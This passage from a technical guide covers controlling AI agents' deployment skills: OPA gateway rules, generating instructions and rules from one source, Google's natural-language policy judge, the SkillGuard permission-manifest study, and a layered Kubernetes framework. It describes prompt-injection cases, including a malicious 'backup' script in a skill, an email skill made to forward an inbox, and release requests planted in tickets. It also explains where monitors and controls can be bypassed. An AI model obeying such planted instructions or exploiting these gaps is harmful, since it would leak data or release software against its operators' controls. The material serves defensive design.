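The gateway should run a call only if the answer is exactly "permit", so that an OPA crash or timeout blocks the release. A timeout after the gateway has sent the deployment command is harder to handle, because the release may or may not have happened. Zhu and Wang give such cases a separate outcome, "indeterminate". If the gateway reported a failure instead, the agent might repeat a release that had already succeeded. The gateway should check which build is running before it lets the agent try again.

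### Generating the text and the rule from one source

The model still needs the rules in its instructions so that it can plan around them. If one person writes the instructions and another writes the Rego, the two versions can drift apart. Suppose the company moves the closing time from 16:00 to 15:00 but changes only one of them:

| Closing time in the skill | Closing time at the gateway | Release requested at 15:30 | How the company finds out |
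|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | 15:00 | The agent prepares it and the gateway refuses | The refusal is in the gateway's log |
| 15:00 | 16:00 | An agent following the skill waits until the next day; one that never loaded it can release | Possibly never, because the gateway refuses nothing |

The first case wastes time. The second is more dangerous, because agents that follow their instructions make the rule look enforced.

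To prevent drift, the company can keep the rule's values in one structured block, such as the YAML for the deployment skill, and run a build script whenever someone changes it:

1. The script checks that the block is complete and has no unfamiliar keys.
2. It fills in a fixed template to produce the sentence for SKILL.md: "Deploy only on weekdays, from 09:00 until just before 16:00 UTC."
3. It writes the same values to a data file for OPA. The Rego rule reads its hours, role and tiers from this file.
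4. It runs test requests against the rule. A release at 15:59 must pass and one at 16:00 must fail.

A template is better than a language model for the second step because it produces the same sentence every time. Liu's GovernSpec compiler works similarly.

Generation can't update text that an agent has already loaded, or the month-old copies that some of Yahoo's engineers were using, so the gateway's refusals should include the current rule and the next opening time. An agent with old instructions would then learn from its first refusal that the window now closes at 15:00.

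### Google's policies in natural language

For some of these checks, Google instead lets administrators write a constraint in plain English, and a language model judges each proposed tool call against it. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the system does not translate the constraint into a policy language first. A gateway intercepts the agent's model output and sends the proposed call, the constraints and the chat history to the judging model. If the verdict is "deny", the gateway replaces the call with a message giving the reason. By default, the judging model also checks that the call matches what the user asked for.

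These policies can control which skills an agent loads, because in Google's Agent Development Kit the agent loads a skill through a tool call. In Google Cloud's example, a constraint forbids loading any skill that can send messages if the chat history contains material from emails, web pages or uploaded documents. An agent that has read a web page then can't load the email skill, so the skill's tools never become available in the session. This is stronger than blocking a skill in Claude Code, where the agent may already have the commands the skill describes.

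A rule like this suits a language model, because enforcing it in Rego would require a company to label every piece of text with its origin and every skill with its effects. Google's second example allows an agent to install only four named software packages, and an ordinary program can check exactly whether a package is on that list.

The deployment rule is also poorly suited to natural language. Google Cloud lists the inputs as the user's prompt, the constraints, the available tools, the chat history and the proposed calls. They don't include a clock, a role directory or an approval record, so a constraint about permitted hours would depend on any information about the time in the conversation. The only verdicts are "allow" and "deny", so the policy can't hold a payment release until a manager responds. The judging model also reads the chat history, where planted text might influence it.

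Google Cloud presents these policies as an addition to access control. For releases, a company could use one to keep the deployment skill out of sessions that contain outside text, and enforce the role, approval and hours requirements with the gateway's rule.

### SkillGuard

In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how much a permission manifest can limit a skill that someone has tampered with. The manifest is a separate file that lists the skill's permissions, such as reading files or posting data to the web, and specifies whether to allow each action, ask the user or deny it. It can also set limits, such as restricting the skill to files in the current workspace.

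SkillGuard runs entirely through the harness's hooks. When a skill loads, SkillGuard adds the skill's declared permissions to the session's list. Before each tool call, it works out which permission the call needs and checks it against that list. For shell commands, a second, read-only agent examines the command and any scripts it refers to. If that analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

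One test used a skill for editing Word documents. An attacker had added a "backup" step with a script to send the document to an outside server. The skill's manifest did not list posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

Pan and colleagues tested whether their list of permissions was broad enough by examining 1,260 published skills. They found explicit actions on resources in 784 of them, and the list's categories covered 1,407 of the 1,408 resources that these skills used.

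They then tested 50 skills on three agents, with and without SkillGuard. Each skill had one version with a malicious instruction that blended into the text and another in which it was obvious. The table shows the number of successful attacks and completed tasks, first without SkillGuard and then with it:

| Agent and model | Blended attacks, of 50 | Obvious attacks, of 50 | Legitimate tasks completed |
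|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29 of 41 |

With SkillGuard, the success rate of blended attacks across the three agents fell from 35.3% to 20.7%, and that of obvious attacks fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. More than half of the blended attacks that had worked without SkillGuard still succeeded.

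SkillGuard reduced task success mainly on Codex CLI, from 97.6% to 78.0%. A company would notice if its agent stopped completing about one task in five, though Pan and colleagues call the decrease slight. They suggest SkillGuard may have blocked legitimate steps that the manifests left out. Codex CLI also had the largest fall in successful attacks, so the same strictness may explain both results.

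SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7% on average. Codex CLI took 92% longer with it and Gemini CLI took 42% longer, but Claude Code took 43% less time because it tended to stop after a refusal instead of retrying.

These tests automatically approved every permission request that a manifest had declared. Pan and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on the protection, since a real user might refuse a suspicious request. User review might add little protection, though, because Claude Code users approve the great majority of permission prompts.

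The results may also look better than they would in practice, because two of the researchers wrote each manifest after studying the safe version of the skill. A dishonest author would write both the skill and its manifest, and could declare permission to post to the web. The models were small, and another model judged whether each attack and task had succeeded.

Some attacks succeeded because they needed only permissions that the skill already had. One made an email skill forward the whole inbox to an outside address, which uses the same permissions as sending a normal email. The deployment skill has the same weakness. If someone plants a release request in a support ticket, the skill needs only its usual permission to deploy to carry it out.

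SkillGuard's manifest has no field for the requester's role or for permitted hours. It could mark deployment as needing confirmation, but the user in the session would be the one to confirm. SkillGuard limits what a skill can do, and the company still needs a gateway rule to control who may release and when.

Two related systems cover other parts of the problem. Zhu and Wang describe SIGIL as tying the skill a company approved to the one the agent loads, which protects against someone swapping the files in between. They point out that an agent may fetch some of a skill's dependencies only after loading it, so a check at load time can miss a later change. VIGIL checks each call against the run so far to catch steps taken in a forbidden order.

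### Layers in the Kubernetes framework

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 framework starts from the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent. Every protection has to work even then, so none of them relies on the model's judgement. Several layers stand between the agent and production:

- **Identity.** Each agent and each type of tool server has its own account, with short-lived credentials.
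- **Isolation.** Code that the agent writes runs in a temporary sandbox that contains no credentials for the cluster.
- **Network.** The agent can connect only to the gateway, the model provider and the service that looks up network addresses. It has no route to the API server, the component of Kubernetes that accepts changes.
- **Gateway.** Each tool call goes through the gateway, which checks its arguments. Tool servers behind it make the change.
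- **Admission.** The API server checks the change again before accepting it.

The admission check covers cases in which the earlier layers fail. If someone steals an agent's credential and bypasses the gateway to reach the API server, the API server still applies its rule. In Podala Narasimha's example, agents may not delete a service, reduce it to zero running copies, or change the areas reserved for the control system and the agents themselves. If the API server can't evaluate the rule, it rejects the agent's change. Engineers can still make repairs when this happens because the rule applies only to agents' accounts.

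The admission check has less information than the gateway. It receives the new configuration and the account making the change, but not the conversation or the manager's approval. Checking the permitted hours requires only a clock, so a company could check them a second time with OPA Gatekeeper, which applies OPA rules at admission. The company would then have another copy of the rule to keep consistent. If the gateway permits rollbacks at any hour and the admission rule doesn't, the API server will reject a rollback at 16:02.

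The rule also has to cover the accounts that make the changes. The example covers accounts in a section of the cluster named "agents", but in normal use the tool servers make the changes. If their accounts are in a different section, the rule catches only an agent that has bypassed the gateway. The company should test the rule with one forbidden change sent through the gateway and another sent directly.

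The framework recommends that agents propose changes to a configuration repository, where a person reviews and merges them. A tool such as Argo CD then applies the merged change under its own account, so neither an admission rule for agents' accounts nor the gateway's deployment rule covers it. The company needs to check the role and approval when someone merges the change, and check the change window when the tool applies it. The agent's own account must not have permission to merge.
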